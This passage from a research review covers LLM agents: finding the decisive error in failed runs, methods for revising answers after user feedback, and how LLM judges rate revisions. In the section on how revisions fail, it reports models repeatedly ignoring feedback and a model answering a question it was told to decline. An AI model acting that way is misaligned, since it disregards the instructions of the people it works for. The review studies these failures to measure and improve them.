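Sᵢ + γ × (sum of wᵢₜSₜ) / (sum of wᵢₜ)

where the sums cover all steps t after i, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later evidence counts. SOAP picks the step with the highest final score.

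Suppose a run has three steps: a wrong click, a reading of the page, and an error message. Their own scores are 4, 3 and 5, so the error message looks most suspicious. The reading depends entirely on the click, the error message depends 80% on the click and 20% on the reading, and γ is 0.6.

| Step | Own score | Weighted average of later scores | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong click | 4 | 3.9 | 6.3 |
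| Reading the page | 3 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Error message | 5 | None | 5.0 |

The click now ranks first. In the experiments, passing evidence back in this way raised SOAP's accuracy on short runs from 39.2% to 47.6%. Accuracy fell to 21.2% when the researchers instead simply took the earliest of the five highest-scoring steps.

On the long runs, however, the last two stages added only about one point, or one more correct prediction in 87. SOAP's result there therefore depends almost entirely on how unusual each step looks by itself, even though downstream contamination ought to be worst in long runs. The method also isn't wholly free of labels, because the researchers used labelled runs to choose the band, γ and other settings.

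SOAP ranks all the steps, so it can also produce a shortlist. The decisive error was among its top three steps in 75% of the short runs and 43% of the long ones. A developer could check those three steps by hand, and an assistant could show them to a user who knows the subject.

Zheng and colleagues also found that models' internal activations contain information about which step is faulty. When asked about each step in turn, Qwen2.5-7B identified the faulty step in 12.7% of the short runs, while a simple classifier that read its activations found it in 47.6%. They conclude that the model encodes the error's location without outputting it. But the classifier was trained on labelled runs, which may explain some of its success, so the gap doesn't show how much of this information the model could have used by itself.

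### Searching logs that are too long to read at once

A benchmark with runs of 10 or even 100 steps understates the difficulty of finding the faulty step. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 50 failed runs whose records had a median length of 286,000 tokens and included configuration files and test results as well as the agent's actions. The models that judged these runs opened files as needed and tended to settle on a plausible cause before reading much of the record.

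After the model's first verdict, Raj and colleagues continued for three more turns, asking it either to reconsider or to challenge its verdict by looking for evidence it had not examined. Claude Opus 4.8's F1 score for identifying the cause rose from 0.47 to 0.48 when it was asked to reconsider, and to 0.61 when it was asked to look for new evidence. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.36 to 0.57 with either prompt, so asking for new evidence was not always necessary.

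The same treatment lowered accuracy on the short Who&When runs. GPT-5.5 found 51.6% of the decisive errors on its first attempt, but only 43.7% after repeated prompts to search further. Such prompts are useful only while the model has more of the run to read. Here it had already read nearly everything, so they mostly pressed it to reconsider a verdict that was often right, much as "Are you sure?" does in a conversation.

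### What a user's correction adds

A log of an agent's actions may not show what the user wanted. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that starts from the user's correction and looks for faults in the material the agent relies on, such as its instructions, company documents and tool descriptions.

In their main example, an employee asks an agent to check a $45,000 consulting invoice. The written procedure requires extra review only above $50,000, so the agent recommends the standard approval. The company had lowered the limit to $25,000 in October, but nobody had updated the procedure. Every tool works and no error message appears. The employee later returns to complain that auditors have flagged the payment because invoices above $25,000 now need approval from the procurement office.

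TRACE handles the complaint in four stages. One model detects that the user is dissatisfied, and a second reduces the correction to the form "Expected X but got Y", where X is a procurement review and Y is a standard approval. TRACE then works backwards from the final response to find the earliest step whose output contains the discrepancy but whose input does not, which in this run is the step where the agent read the procedure.

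A third model tests this as a hypothesis. It opens the procedure, searches the company's documents for the current policy, confirms that the two disagree, and only then recommends changing the limit. A person approves the change, which can't undo the payment but prevents the same mistake with the next invoice.

Zhao and colleagues tested TRACE on 60 synthetic complaints, each with a known fault. It identified the responsible step in 72.7% of cases and proposed an "effective" fix in 82%, meaning that it chose the right file and the right operation, such as updating a document or creating a missing one. They did not rerun the tasks with the fixes applied. The 72.7% figure may be an average or come from a smaller set, because no whole number of cases out of 60 gives that percentage.

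TRACE recommended the right fix more often than it identified the faulty step, because checking the sources can lead to the right fix even after a wrong diagnosis. When it identified the wrong step, it still recommended the right change 67% of the time. The check also shows whether a document is outdated or missing, which is often unclear from a correction alone. For faults in the knowledge base, TRACE chose the right operation in 83% of cases with the check and 33% without it.

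Long runs were again harder. On ten complex cases of 14 or 15 steps, TRACE found the responsible step in four. A version that judged each step separately found it in only two, because the faulty content appeared in several steps and each looked responsible.

The synthetic data leave much of the problem untested. Every complaint followed a real fault, and every fault had a known correction. The complaints were also easy to recognise. A model with a one-line prompt detected all 60 without a false alarm, whereas detectors on real ChatGPT conversations did only modestly better than chance. In the simulated logs, the agent's written reasoning often named the document it was following. A real agent may not mention its source, and many commercial models hide their reasoning.

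Zhao and colleagues did not run TRACE without the user's correction, so how much the correction contributed is unknown. Results from Who&When suggest that knowing the right answer helps a little. Providing it raised ErrorProbe's accuracy with GPT-5 from 49.2% to 53.4% on short runs and from 16.1% to 17.2% on long ones. But the employee's correction also gives the rule that the agent broke, and a search for "$25,000" or "procurement" leads almost directly to the relevant policy. If the employee had written only "that was wrong", TRACE would have had nothing to put in place of X.

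### Several causes, or no faulty step

The definition of a decisive error works best when one mistake explains the failure. Suppose an agent has to convert a price into euros, and gets the price wrong at step 2 and the exchange rate wrong at step 6. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, step 2 is decisive because the later steps are also adjusted to be correct after it is fixed. A system that repairs only step 2 will still give the wrong amount. It has to redo the later steps too, and it may repeat the mistake at step 6.

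The invoice example also has more than one cause. The database showed that this supplier normally needed a procurement review and that approval for the purchase was still pending. The agent ignored both because the procedure did not tell it to check them. TRACE assigns most of the blame to the procedure, which is sensible for whoever maintains the documents. A model developer might reasonably conclude that the model should have noticed the warnings. Asking the same agent to try again is unlikely to help unless it also checks information the procedure doesn't mention.

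Raj and colleagues sort causes into the model, the software that connects it to its tools, the environment it works in, and the grader that decides whether it succeeded. Models tend to overlook the last two at first. On its first reading of the 50 long records, Opus 4.8 identified only 5% of the cases where the test was defective. Prompting it once more to look for new evidence raised this to 50%, with no false alarms.

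If a request is ambiguous, there may be no faulty step to find. In the database example, "inactive" could refer to an account's status or to accounts unused for a year. If the model chooses the first meaning and the user intended the second, all eight steps may be correct for the model's reading of the request. SOAP would still flag one of them, because it always selects the highest-scoring step, and so would a model given a prompt that doesn't allow the answer "none". Asking the user which accounts they meant would locate the problem more reliably than searching the steps.

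## Ways to revise an answer after feedback

After the user or the model finds a fault, a system can correct the answer in four main ways. They differ in the input the model receives and how much of the old text stays unchanged.

| Method | What the model sees | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Regeneration | The original request | Nothing |
| Revision in the conversation | The request, the earlier answers and the user's complaints | Nothing, though the model can copy old text |
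| Editing in place | The request and the old answer, which the user has corrected and cut short | The text that the user keeps |
| Rewriting marked passages | The request, the old answer and the user's marks | The unmarked text, if the model follows its instructions |

In the database example, only step six is wrong, but regeneration replaces all eight steps. Regeneration suits short answers, answers that took the wrong approach, and cases where the user's complaint gives little detail about what to fix.

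The user can ask for a revision in the conversation, for example by writing "Add the condition status = 'inactive'", and the model produces a new version. Ordinary chatbots work this way. This method suits requests that affect the whole answer, such as switching to a different database system, but the model has to find where the correction belongs and copy the other steps accurately.

To edit in place, the user types the condition into step six and deletes any later steps that relied on the old command. The model then continues from the corrected text, and steps one to five can't change. This resembles backtracking from a known mistake, except that the user supplies the corrected step. It suits people who know the correction and can see which later steps depend on it.

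Users can mark the faulty passage in an answer and say what is wrong with it. For example, a user might highlight a command and note that it would delete active accounts. The model then rewrites the command and leaves the rest alone. This method suits long answers with several separate faults, and users who can recognise a fault but not fix it. However, an unmarked step may depend on the old wording. If the model renames a table in step six, step seven may still use the old name and stop working.

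### Editing the answer in place

*In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025), accepted by the machine learning conference ICML for 2026, compared this method with ordinary conversation. GPT-5-mini stood in for the user. Given the right answer, it wrote a comment that identified the earliest serious error and suggested a fix without revealing the final answer. In the conversation condition, the model being tested received this comment as the next message. In the in-place condition, GPT-5-mini also edited the faulty sentence and deleted later text that might depend on it, and the model continued from there.

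The table gives results for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MATH-hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The three smaller models could revise each answer up to nine times, and the two larger ones up to four times.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Conversation | In place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, GPQA | 5.6% | 27.0% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GPQA | 10.3% | 46.0% | 69.0% |
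| Llama 3.1 8B, GPQA | 4.0% | 43.7% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH-hard | 55.0% | 86.2% | 92.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, GPQA | 17.5% | 51.6% | 58.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPQA | 18.3% | 50.8% | 53.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, MATH-hard | 78.2% | 91.0% | 92.4% |

Editing in place did better in every row, but the gap was much smaller for the larger models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gap was three of the 126 GPQA questions. Larger models are better at following instructions in a conversation, so they may benefit less from editing in place. The accuracy figures are cumulative, with a question counted as solved once any attempt is right, so they don't measure how often either method changes a right answer to a wrong one.

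The in-place method used far fewer tokens. By the last turn on MATH-hard, Qwen2.5 7B was processing about 13,400 input tokens and generating 1,500 in the conversation condition, compared with 1,500 and 190 in the in-place condition. These counts exclude the work of making the edit, which the user would normally do.

To test which part of the method mattered, Choi and colleagues made the same edits but sent the edited answer as a new message at the end of the full conversation. On GPQA, Gemma 3 4B then scored 51.6%, close to its in-place result, so most of its gain came from writing the correction into the answer. On MATH-hard, Qwen2.5 7B scored 85.8% with the edited message, which was no improvement. It improved only when it continued directly from the corrected text, without the old attempts in its input.

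In-place editing had a smaller advantage over conversation when the comment identified an error but didn't include a fix. Given such comments, Gemma 3 4B reached only 15.1% on GPQA with in-place edits and 11.1% in conversation. Removing the faulty text still helped, but much less than providing the correction.

GPT-5-mini also edited poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged only 40.6% of its MATH-hard edits for Gemma 3 4B appropriate, and most of the rest applied only part of the comment or deleted too much. An expert might do better, but a user who doesn't understand the later steps could easily delete too much or too little.

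Editing in place can also fail to protect the correct parts of an answer. On logic puzzles, where the model fills in a grid, the two larger models generally kept more of their correct cells in ordinary conversation than with in-place editing. The text before an edit stays fixed, but the model has to rewrite the final grid and can change any cell. The in-place method offset these losses by correcting more cells that the feedback had not mentioned.

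Fifteen people also tried the methods on summaries of scientific papers they already knew. They were more satisfied with the final summary and much less tired after editing in place than after giving feedback in conversation. They gave the highest ratings to a mixed mode that let them choose either method for each correction. This is plausible for summaries because fixing a wrong number by hand takes a few keystrokes, while restructuring a paragraph takes much longer. However, the participants knew which method they were using, and the ratings were their own opinions rather than independent checks of the summaries.

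In-place editing needs a model that can continue from text the user supplies, which many chatbots don't allow. *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that works through ordinary prompts. A program compares the user's edited answer with the original to separate the edit from the text before and after it. The program shortens the text before the edit, highlights the edit and removes most of the text after it. Another model then turns the result into a new prompt.

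Zhou and colleagues added this last stage because a model given the edited text directly sometimes repeated its old, wrong continuation. The program also replaces numbers outside the edit with placeholders to prevent this. On science and mathematics problems, the method improved the success rate of corrections by more than 25% over conversation and used about 40% fewer tokens.

### Rewriting marked passages from left to right

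Marking a passage takes less effort than correcting it. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators read long answers that Llama 3.1 8B had written about reviews, news stories, encyclopedia articles and research papers. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked and chose reasons from a list. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer.

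The same model then revised its answer as follows:

1. It received the source document, its old answer and all of one annotator's marks and reasons.
2. It rewrote the first disliked passage, with permission to adjust the surrounding words if the sentence needed it.
3. It moved right to the next disliked passage and changed that, keeping the earlier correction.
4. It continued until it had dealt with every disliked passage, which produced a chain of versions that each differed from the previous one by a single edit.

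The model wrote the whole chain in response to one prompt. A program measured how much the text changed at each step, and the researchers discarded and regenerated any chain with several edits in one step or changes in separate places. The 277 answers produced 1,303 steps in all.

If the database user marked the delete command in step six and a wrong table name in step eight, the model would correct step six first and could then take the new command into account when correcting step eight. This order is less helpful when an early passage depends on a later one. For example, after correcting step six, the model would have to go back and change the phrase "remove all accounts" in the introduction.

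CH-Wang and colleagues built the chains mainly to produce training data. Each pair of neighbouring versions becomes a preference pair, from which the model learns to favour the later version. Usually, people are asked which of two separate answers they prefer, but those answers may differ in dozens of ways, and the preference doesn't show which difference mattered.

The researchers trained versions of the model on different kinds of pairs and had people compare the results. The table gives each version's Elo score, a rating from chess in which a higher score means more wins.

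| Training data | Elo score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Two separate answers, ranked by people | 1465 |
| Original answer and first edit | 1525 |
| Original answer and final rewrite | 1612 |
| Every pair of neighbouring versions | 1634 |

The model trained on neighbouring versions scored 169 points higher than the one trained on ranked answers, which means it should win about 73% of comparisons between them. It scored only 22 points higher than the model trained on the original and the final rewrite, a difference small enough to be chance. Most of the benefit therefore came from revising the answers according to the marks, and much less from keeping the intermediate versions.

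Marking passages also took annotators little extra time. They spent 419 seconds on a pair of answers when they only chose the better one, and 455 seconds when they also marked passages. But they were paid to read both answers closely, and a chatbot user who has only skimmed an answer would have to read it closely before marking it.

The intermediate versions may not always be improvements. If an annotator dislikes the formal tone of three paragraphs, changing only the first leaves an answer with two different tones, yet it is still labeled better than the original for training. Training on these step-by-step pairs with one standard method sometimes made the model's output break down. The researchers tested only an 8B model, so the benefit for much larger models is unknown.

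### How revisions fail

In their experiments with repeated attempts, Yen and colleagues studied how models use feedback by having Claude Opus 5.5 examine 842 revisions of code, specialist work and answers to detailed instructions. Claude listed each change requested in the feedback and judged whether the model made it in the next attempt.

| What the revision addressed | Revisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
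| None of the feedback | 186 | 22% |
| Some of the feedback | 289 | 34% |
| All of the feedback | 367 | 44% |

Claude Sonnet labelled a sample of 165 revisions separately and agreed on the category for 80% of them. Agreement was lowest on the specialist tasks, where it is harder to judge whether a revision meets a requirement. The shares also combine models that behave very differently. In the coding tests, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions and 6% of DeepSeek V3.2's were identical to the previous attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted the same code.

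In one coding task, the hidden tests called a function named `any_account_below_zero`, but the instructions never gave that name. The feedback included it by showing the failed call. Sonnet renamed its function and passed on the second attempt. Qwen3 Coder Flash submitted the same code three times. Its fourth attempt described the mismatch in the explanation but kept the old name in the code, and its fifth was the same as its first. The model had evidently located the error, so more help locating it would not have been enough.

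A revision can also change the wrong part of an answer. GPT-5.2 was playing a side-job adviser that had to decline unrelated questions, and a user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant. According to the feedback, the model should have declined. GPT-5.2 answered the question in every revision and changed only the side job it recommended, from painting at live events to pet portraits and then commissions. Gemini 3 Flash received the same kind of feedback and added the refusal on its third attempt.

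A revision that addresses all of the feedback can still fail because it introduces an error into something that was right. GPT-5.2's podcast review missed four of 18 requirements at first and never passed. The table lists the requirements it failed on each attempt.

| Attempt | Failed requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Flag generalisations about groups; flag discriminatory questions; don't rewrite seriously unethical content; use the three status labels |
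| 2 | Flag discriminatory questions; don't rewrite seriously unethical content; use the three status labels |
| 3 | Flag generalisations about groups; use the three status labels |
| 4 | Flag generalisations about groups |
| 5 | Don't rewrite seriously unethical content |

The fourth attempt needed only one more correction. In the fifth, the model made that correction but also suggested new wording for content it was supposed to pass to someone else. Some of the change in the table may come from the grader, which was more lenient about the labels in the later attempts.

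When an answer has to meet many requirements, a small risk of breaking each one adds up. On the specialist tasks with informed critics, the best attempt failed about 2% of the criteria that the first attempt had met. If a revision had an independent 2% chance of breaking each of 17 requirements, it would break at least one about 29% of the time. Keeping the sections that already pass unchanged would reduce this risk, but not for requirements that apply throughout the answer, such as consistent labels.

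Models also differ in how many revisions are worth making. On the specialist tasks, Gemini 3 Flash made 86% of its total gain on the first retry, while Claude Opus 4.7 made only a third of its gain on that retry and kept improving up to the fifth attempt. The two received different styles of feedback, which may explain some of the difference. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) found a similar split in programming tasks. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, improved over many attempts, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini often stopped improving after one or two.

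### Summarising earlier attempts

Old attempts take up space in the model's input, so a system might replace them with a summary. Yen and colleagues compared 2,520 pairs of runs. In each pair, the model saw its full earlier attempts in one run and a summary of them in the other.

| Benchmark and type of task | Change in success with a summary |
|---|---|
| HealthBench, health questions | −14.4 points |
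| ResearchRubrics, research reports | −7.2 points |
| CLBench DKR, specialist reasoning | −6.1 points |
| AdvancedIF, detailed instructions | −0.5 points |
| HumanEval Pro, code | +0.5 points |
| MBPP Pro, code | +1.8 points |

Replacing earlier attempts with a summary may harm code less than health answers, because the model can rewrite a short program from the problem statement and the latest failed test. A health answer may have met some requirements through particular warnings or questions, which the model may leave out if the summary does. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (Tu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that keeping only selected parts of earlier attempts also did no better than keeping everything.

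This does not necessarily contradict the finding that small models do better when old errors are removed from their input. An in-place edit removes the error and keeps the exact wording of the correct text before it, while a summary can lose that wording and keep the wrong idea. Choi and colleagues also tested a shorter history that kept the latest answer in full with the three most recent comments. On GPQA, all three small models did slightly worse with this history than with the full conversation. Shortening the history therefore doesn't help by itself, and the effect depends on what the system removes.

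### Feedback Friction

A revision may fail because the feedback was poor or because the model didn't use it. To separate these causes, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models feedback that was close to complete in *Feedback Friction*. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained to the model which step was wrong and how to correct it, using the right answer, the model's earlier attempts and, where one existed, a full worked solution. A filter replaced the final answer with "[masked]" wherever it appeared in the feedback, so the model still had to work it out. Each model had up to ten attempts per question.

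The researchers compared the results with a target accuracy, the score a model would get if it acted on all the usable feedback. The target is below 100% because GPT-4.1 mini's feedback was sometimes bad. Llama 3.3, two Llama 4 models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, all fell short of the target. After ten attempts, the best models were still 3–8% below it on GPQA and 15–25% below it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The AIME range is imprecise because the competition has only 30 problems.

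With detailed feedback, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four attempts.

The models also repeated answers they had been told were wrong. MMLU questions have four options, so a model could get the right answer by the fourth attempt just by never repeating a rejected option. Instead, the models often returned to the same one or two options.

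o4-mini sorted the errors that remained after ten attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It attributed between 63% and 100% of them, depending on the benchmark and the version of the model, to failure to use clear and accurate feedback. People who checked a sample agreed with 96% of its labels. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it blamed poor feedback for about 30% of the errors, so even a feedback writer with the right answer was sometimes unhelpful.

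Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations and found little support for any of them:

- Overconfidence: models that gave their first answers a higher probability were no less likely to correct them.
- Familiar subjects: the popularity of a question's subject on Wikipedia had no consistent relation to whether the model corrected its answer.
- Long reasoning: questions that needed more steps were not noticeably more resistant to correction.
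- Unusually difficult questions: different models got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone don't explain the problem.

These tests looked for correlations, so they make it unlikely that any one of these factors is the main cause, but they don't rule out smaller effects. Making the models' answers more random barely helped. Generating 25 answers at a time and discarding any that repeated an earlier wrong answer worked better, but accuracy still fell short of the target. The old errors in the models' input may be part of the cause, since removing them helped the small models in the in-place experiments. But small models still often failed to apply feedback to logic puzzles when their input contained only the latest answer and comment.

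Newer models than those in that study follow clear feedback much more reliably. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave models 1,000 problems from 11 fields, each with a checklist, and told them after every attempt which items they had missed. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from about 19% to 98.4% in five turns, and most other large models passed 90%. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 28.7 points. This test was easier in one respect, because a missed checklist item can describe what the answer should contain, while Jiang and colleagues hid the final answer.

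Newer models still fall short on harder tasks. In experiments by Yen and colleagues, seven models each solved 93–100% of the AdvancedIF tasks within five attempts when they could see which requirements they had failed. But with the best feedback the researchers tried, models solved 50–80% of the HealthBench tasks, 27–50% of the specialist reasoning tasks and 7–27% of the research reports. Some of these failures may come from a lack of knowledge or skill rather than a failure to use feedback.

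Real complaints are also harder to resolve than planted errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of complaints from real conversations when it had the user's feedback, and in 70% without it. Qwen3-8B fixed 53% with feedback and 26% without it. None of these experiments repeats the original test on current models, but they suggest that a capable model will usually make one clearly described correction and has much more trouble meeting many requirements at once.

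### Keeping the old answer or starting again

A local edit keeps the parts of an answer that were right, but regenerating the whole answer lets the model try a different approach if the first one was wrong. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of making a mistake in each step it writes. If it regenerates all eight steps of the database answer, the chance that they are all correct is 0.95⁸, or 66%. If the user corrects step six and the model rewrites only steps seven and eight, the chance is 0.95², or 90%, provided the first five steps were right.

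That comparison assumes that the approach was right. If the model misunderstood what the user meant by "inactive", correcting one command may leave other steps that still rely on the wrong meaning. If a regenerated answer has an 80% chance of taking the right approach, its overall chance of success is 53%, and the local edit is better unless the old approach had more than about a 41% chance of being wrong.

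Nobody knows these probabilities for a real answer, but the user's complaint and the revision history give some indication. A complaint about one command, table name or date favours a local edit. A complaint that the answer misses the point favours starting again, as does a second or third revision that repeats the same mistake. When each revision fails in a different place, as in the podcast review, regenerating the whole answer could break any of the requirements it already meets, so it may be better to keep the best version and change only the part that still fails.

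When the original request caused the misunderstanding, the user can correct the request and start again instead of correcting the answer. For example, the user might change "inactive accounts" to "accounts unused for a year". The model then has the intended meaning without seeing the earlier steps based on the wrong one.

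## Whether feedback improves the revision, and how that is measured

Two research groups used real conversations to test whether a user's complaint helps a model improve its answer, and they disagree. Liu and colleagues found that revisions based on complaints were no better than regenerated answers, and often scored much worse. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that feedback helps models fix many more problems, and that the usual way of comparing answers does not detect the improvement.

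### Revised answers against regenerated ones

Liu and colleagues took 1,000 exchanges each from LMSYS and WildChat in which a program had detected a complaint. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than those that wrote the original answers, then answered each request twice, once from scratch and once by revising the original answer using the complaint.

A reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer, then compared the answers twice, once given only the original request and once given the complaint as well.

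| Comparison | Judged on the request alone | Judged with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Revised beats regenerated, LMSYS | 19% | 48% |
| Revised beats regenerated, WildChat | 9% | 44% |
| Revised beats old answer, LMSYS | 61% | 89% |
| Revised beats old answer, WildChat | 46% | 84% |
| Regenerated beats old answer, LMSYS | 86% | 81% |
| Regenerated beats old answer, WildChat | 90% | 89% |

Showing the complaint to the reward model raised the revised answer's win rate on LMSYS from 19% to 48%, so the revisions must have contained something the users had asked for. But the revised answer still won slightly less than half the time, even though it was the only one written using the complaint. The WildChat results are worse. Judged on the request alone, GPT-4o-mini's revisions beat the old answers only 46% of the time, while its regenerated answers beat them 90% of the time.

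Liu and colleagues also trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to produce the new answers to the original requests. GPT-4 then graded the trained models on two benchmarks, where higher scores are better. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions that people wrote for the benchmark. WildBench uses longer and harder requests from real users.

| Model and source of complaints | MT-Bench, regenerated | MT-Bench, revised | WildBench, regenerated | WildBench, revised |
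|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Training on revised answers gave better results on MT-Bench in three of four cases and worse results on WildBench in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that targeted revisions may help only with easier questions. They also suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. The second explanation fits the training method, which could teach a model to answer the original pasta request with the vegan recipe.

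### Fixing the problem that the user raised

Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked whether the new answer dealt with the user's complaint. They used 1,000 real complaints, after Gemini 3 Flash filtered out those that reflected one person's tastes or circumstances. Each model revised the old answer with and without seeing the complaint, and nothing else differed. As noted earlier, seeing the complaint raised the fix rate from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B.

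They then gave the same pairs of revisions to an LLM judge, a language model that scores answers or chooses the better of two. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the conversation but not the complaint. It chose the revisions made without feedback more often, although they had fixed fewer problems. For Gemini 3 Flash, it chose the revision without feedback in 55.4% of cases and the one with feedback in 32.5%, and called the rest ties. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 51.8% and 35.0%.

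These preferences may be reasonable, since both revisions may have fixed the problem and the one without feedback may have been better in other ways. The researchers therefore looked separately at the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem.

| Problem and reviser | Cases | Judge chose the fixed answer | Judge chose the other | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
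| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |

On real complaints, the judge chose Gemini 3 Flash's successful revision only about a third of the time. The results on planted errors are more reliable because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. The judge still chose the faulty revision in 39% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases with planted errors.

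### Whether models misjudge what they cannot fix

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that a model is a poor judge of errors it cannot fix. In the database example, a model that rereads the eight steps and misses the missing condition has no basis for rating a version that includes it higher. Feedback helps most with errors that models miss on their own, so an LLM judge would be least reliable in those cases.

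In one test, Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B. In every pair, Qwen3-8B had fixed a planted error when given feedback and failed to fix it without it, so one answer was clearly right. The pairs were then grouped by how well Gemini 3 Flash had done when it revised the same faulty answers itself.

| Gemini 3 Flash as a reviser | Correct choices as a judge |
|---|---|
| Fixed the error with and without feedback | 87.7% |
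| Fixed the error only with feedback | 72.2% |

The judge was 15.5 points less accurate on errors it had needed help to fix. The researchers used Qwen3-8B's revisions because Gemini 3 Flash's own revisions would not have worked for the first group, where both of its versions were right.

A more capable judge helps when the reviser is weak. Qwen3-8B chose its own successful revisions 67.6% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro chose them 80.8% of the time. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions of planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro performed almost equally well as judges (54.4% and 54.6%). If this pattern holds, judges' failure to choose successful revisions is most serious for the strongest models, since there is no much stronger model to judge them.

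Other research supports part of this account. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that LLM judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested the link between answering and judging more directly by having eleven models answer questions and then judge other models' answers to the same questions. On MMLU Pro, Llama 3.1 405B's F1 score as a judge was 89% on questions it had answered correctly and 33% on the rest.

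Much of that gap arose because the judges tended to call answers correct, and other models' answers were more often correct on questions the judge could answer. Lin and colleagues therefore controlled for whether the answer under review was correct. The remaining correlation between answering a question correctly and judging an answer to it correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never reached 0.5.

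The same bias can't explain the gap between 87.7% and 72.2%, because each of those pairs had one right and one wrong answer. But some errors may be hard for any model to notice, whether it is revising or judging. A better test would be whether a model's failures as a reviser predict its own mistakes as a judge better than they predict another model's mistakes.

### The judge's preference for polish

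A judge that couldn't detect the error at all should choose each answer about half the time. On real complaints, the judge chose Gemini 3 Flash's successful revision only 34% of the time, so something other than missing the error must have led it to prefer the revision made without feedback.

When a planted error was the only difference between two answers, the judge preferred the original in 97–99% of comparisons. Even if every failure had been among Gemini 3 Flash's 205 hard cases, the judge would have chosen the better answer in more than three quarters of them. But when it compared two separate revisions in those cases, it chose the successful one only 54.6% of the time. Separate revisions differ in many ways, and the other differences apparently made the error harder for the judge to detect.

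Style seems to be one of those differences. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model classify the main change in each revision, and found that feedback led to more content changes and fewer style changes. They also had Gemini 3 Flash revise its answers again when its first revision had failed to fix the error, with and without feedback. The judge preferred the version without feedback by 57.3% to 28.9%. In the 123 cases where only the version with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose it 34.2% of the time, so a second round of general polishing influenced the judge's choice more than the correction did.

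Using several judges may not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that three leading models from different companies were each 91–93% accurate as judges, but made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. By a standard formula, three judges with that correlation provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones.

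### How reliable the fix rates are

The fix rates also come from an LLM judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro was given the user's complaint and judged whether the new answer addressed it, which favors the revision that had seen the complaint. If the database user wrongly says the table is called "customers", a revision that follows the complaint will change the name and count as a success, though the command will now fail. Keeping the right name, as a revision made without the complaint may do, would count as a failure.

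This isn't a problem for planted errors, because the judge received the true correction. For real complaints, Don-Yehiya and colleagues call the measure only an approximation. They found a Cohen's kappa between the judge's verdicts and those of human annotators of 0.81 on planted errors but only 0.24 on real conversations.

If pₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then kappa is

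κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose that the LLM judge and a person each mark 60% of answers as addressing the complaint. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would mark yes in 36% of cases and no in 16%, so they would agree on 52% by chance. The table shows the percentage agreement that each of the two kappa values would then represent, both for this case and for judges who each mark 80% of answers yes.

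| Share of yes verdicts | Agreement by chance | Agreement at κ = 0.24 | Agreement at κ = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 64% | 91% |
| 80% | 68% | 76% | 94% |

On real conversations, the LLM judge and the annotators may have disagreed on a quarter to a third of cases. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 63 answers, and the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.5.

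Random errors by the judge would make the benefit of feedback look smaller than it is. If the judge is too lenient towards answers that visibly follow the complaint, the benefit will look too large. The rise from 70% to 89% could therefore be an underestimate or an overestimate.

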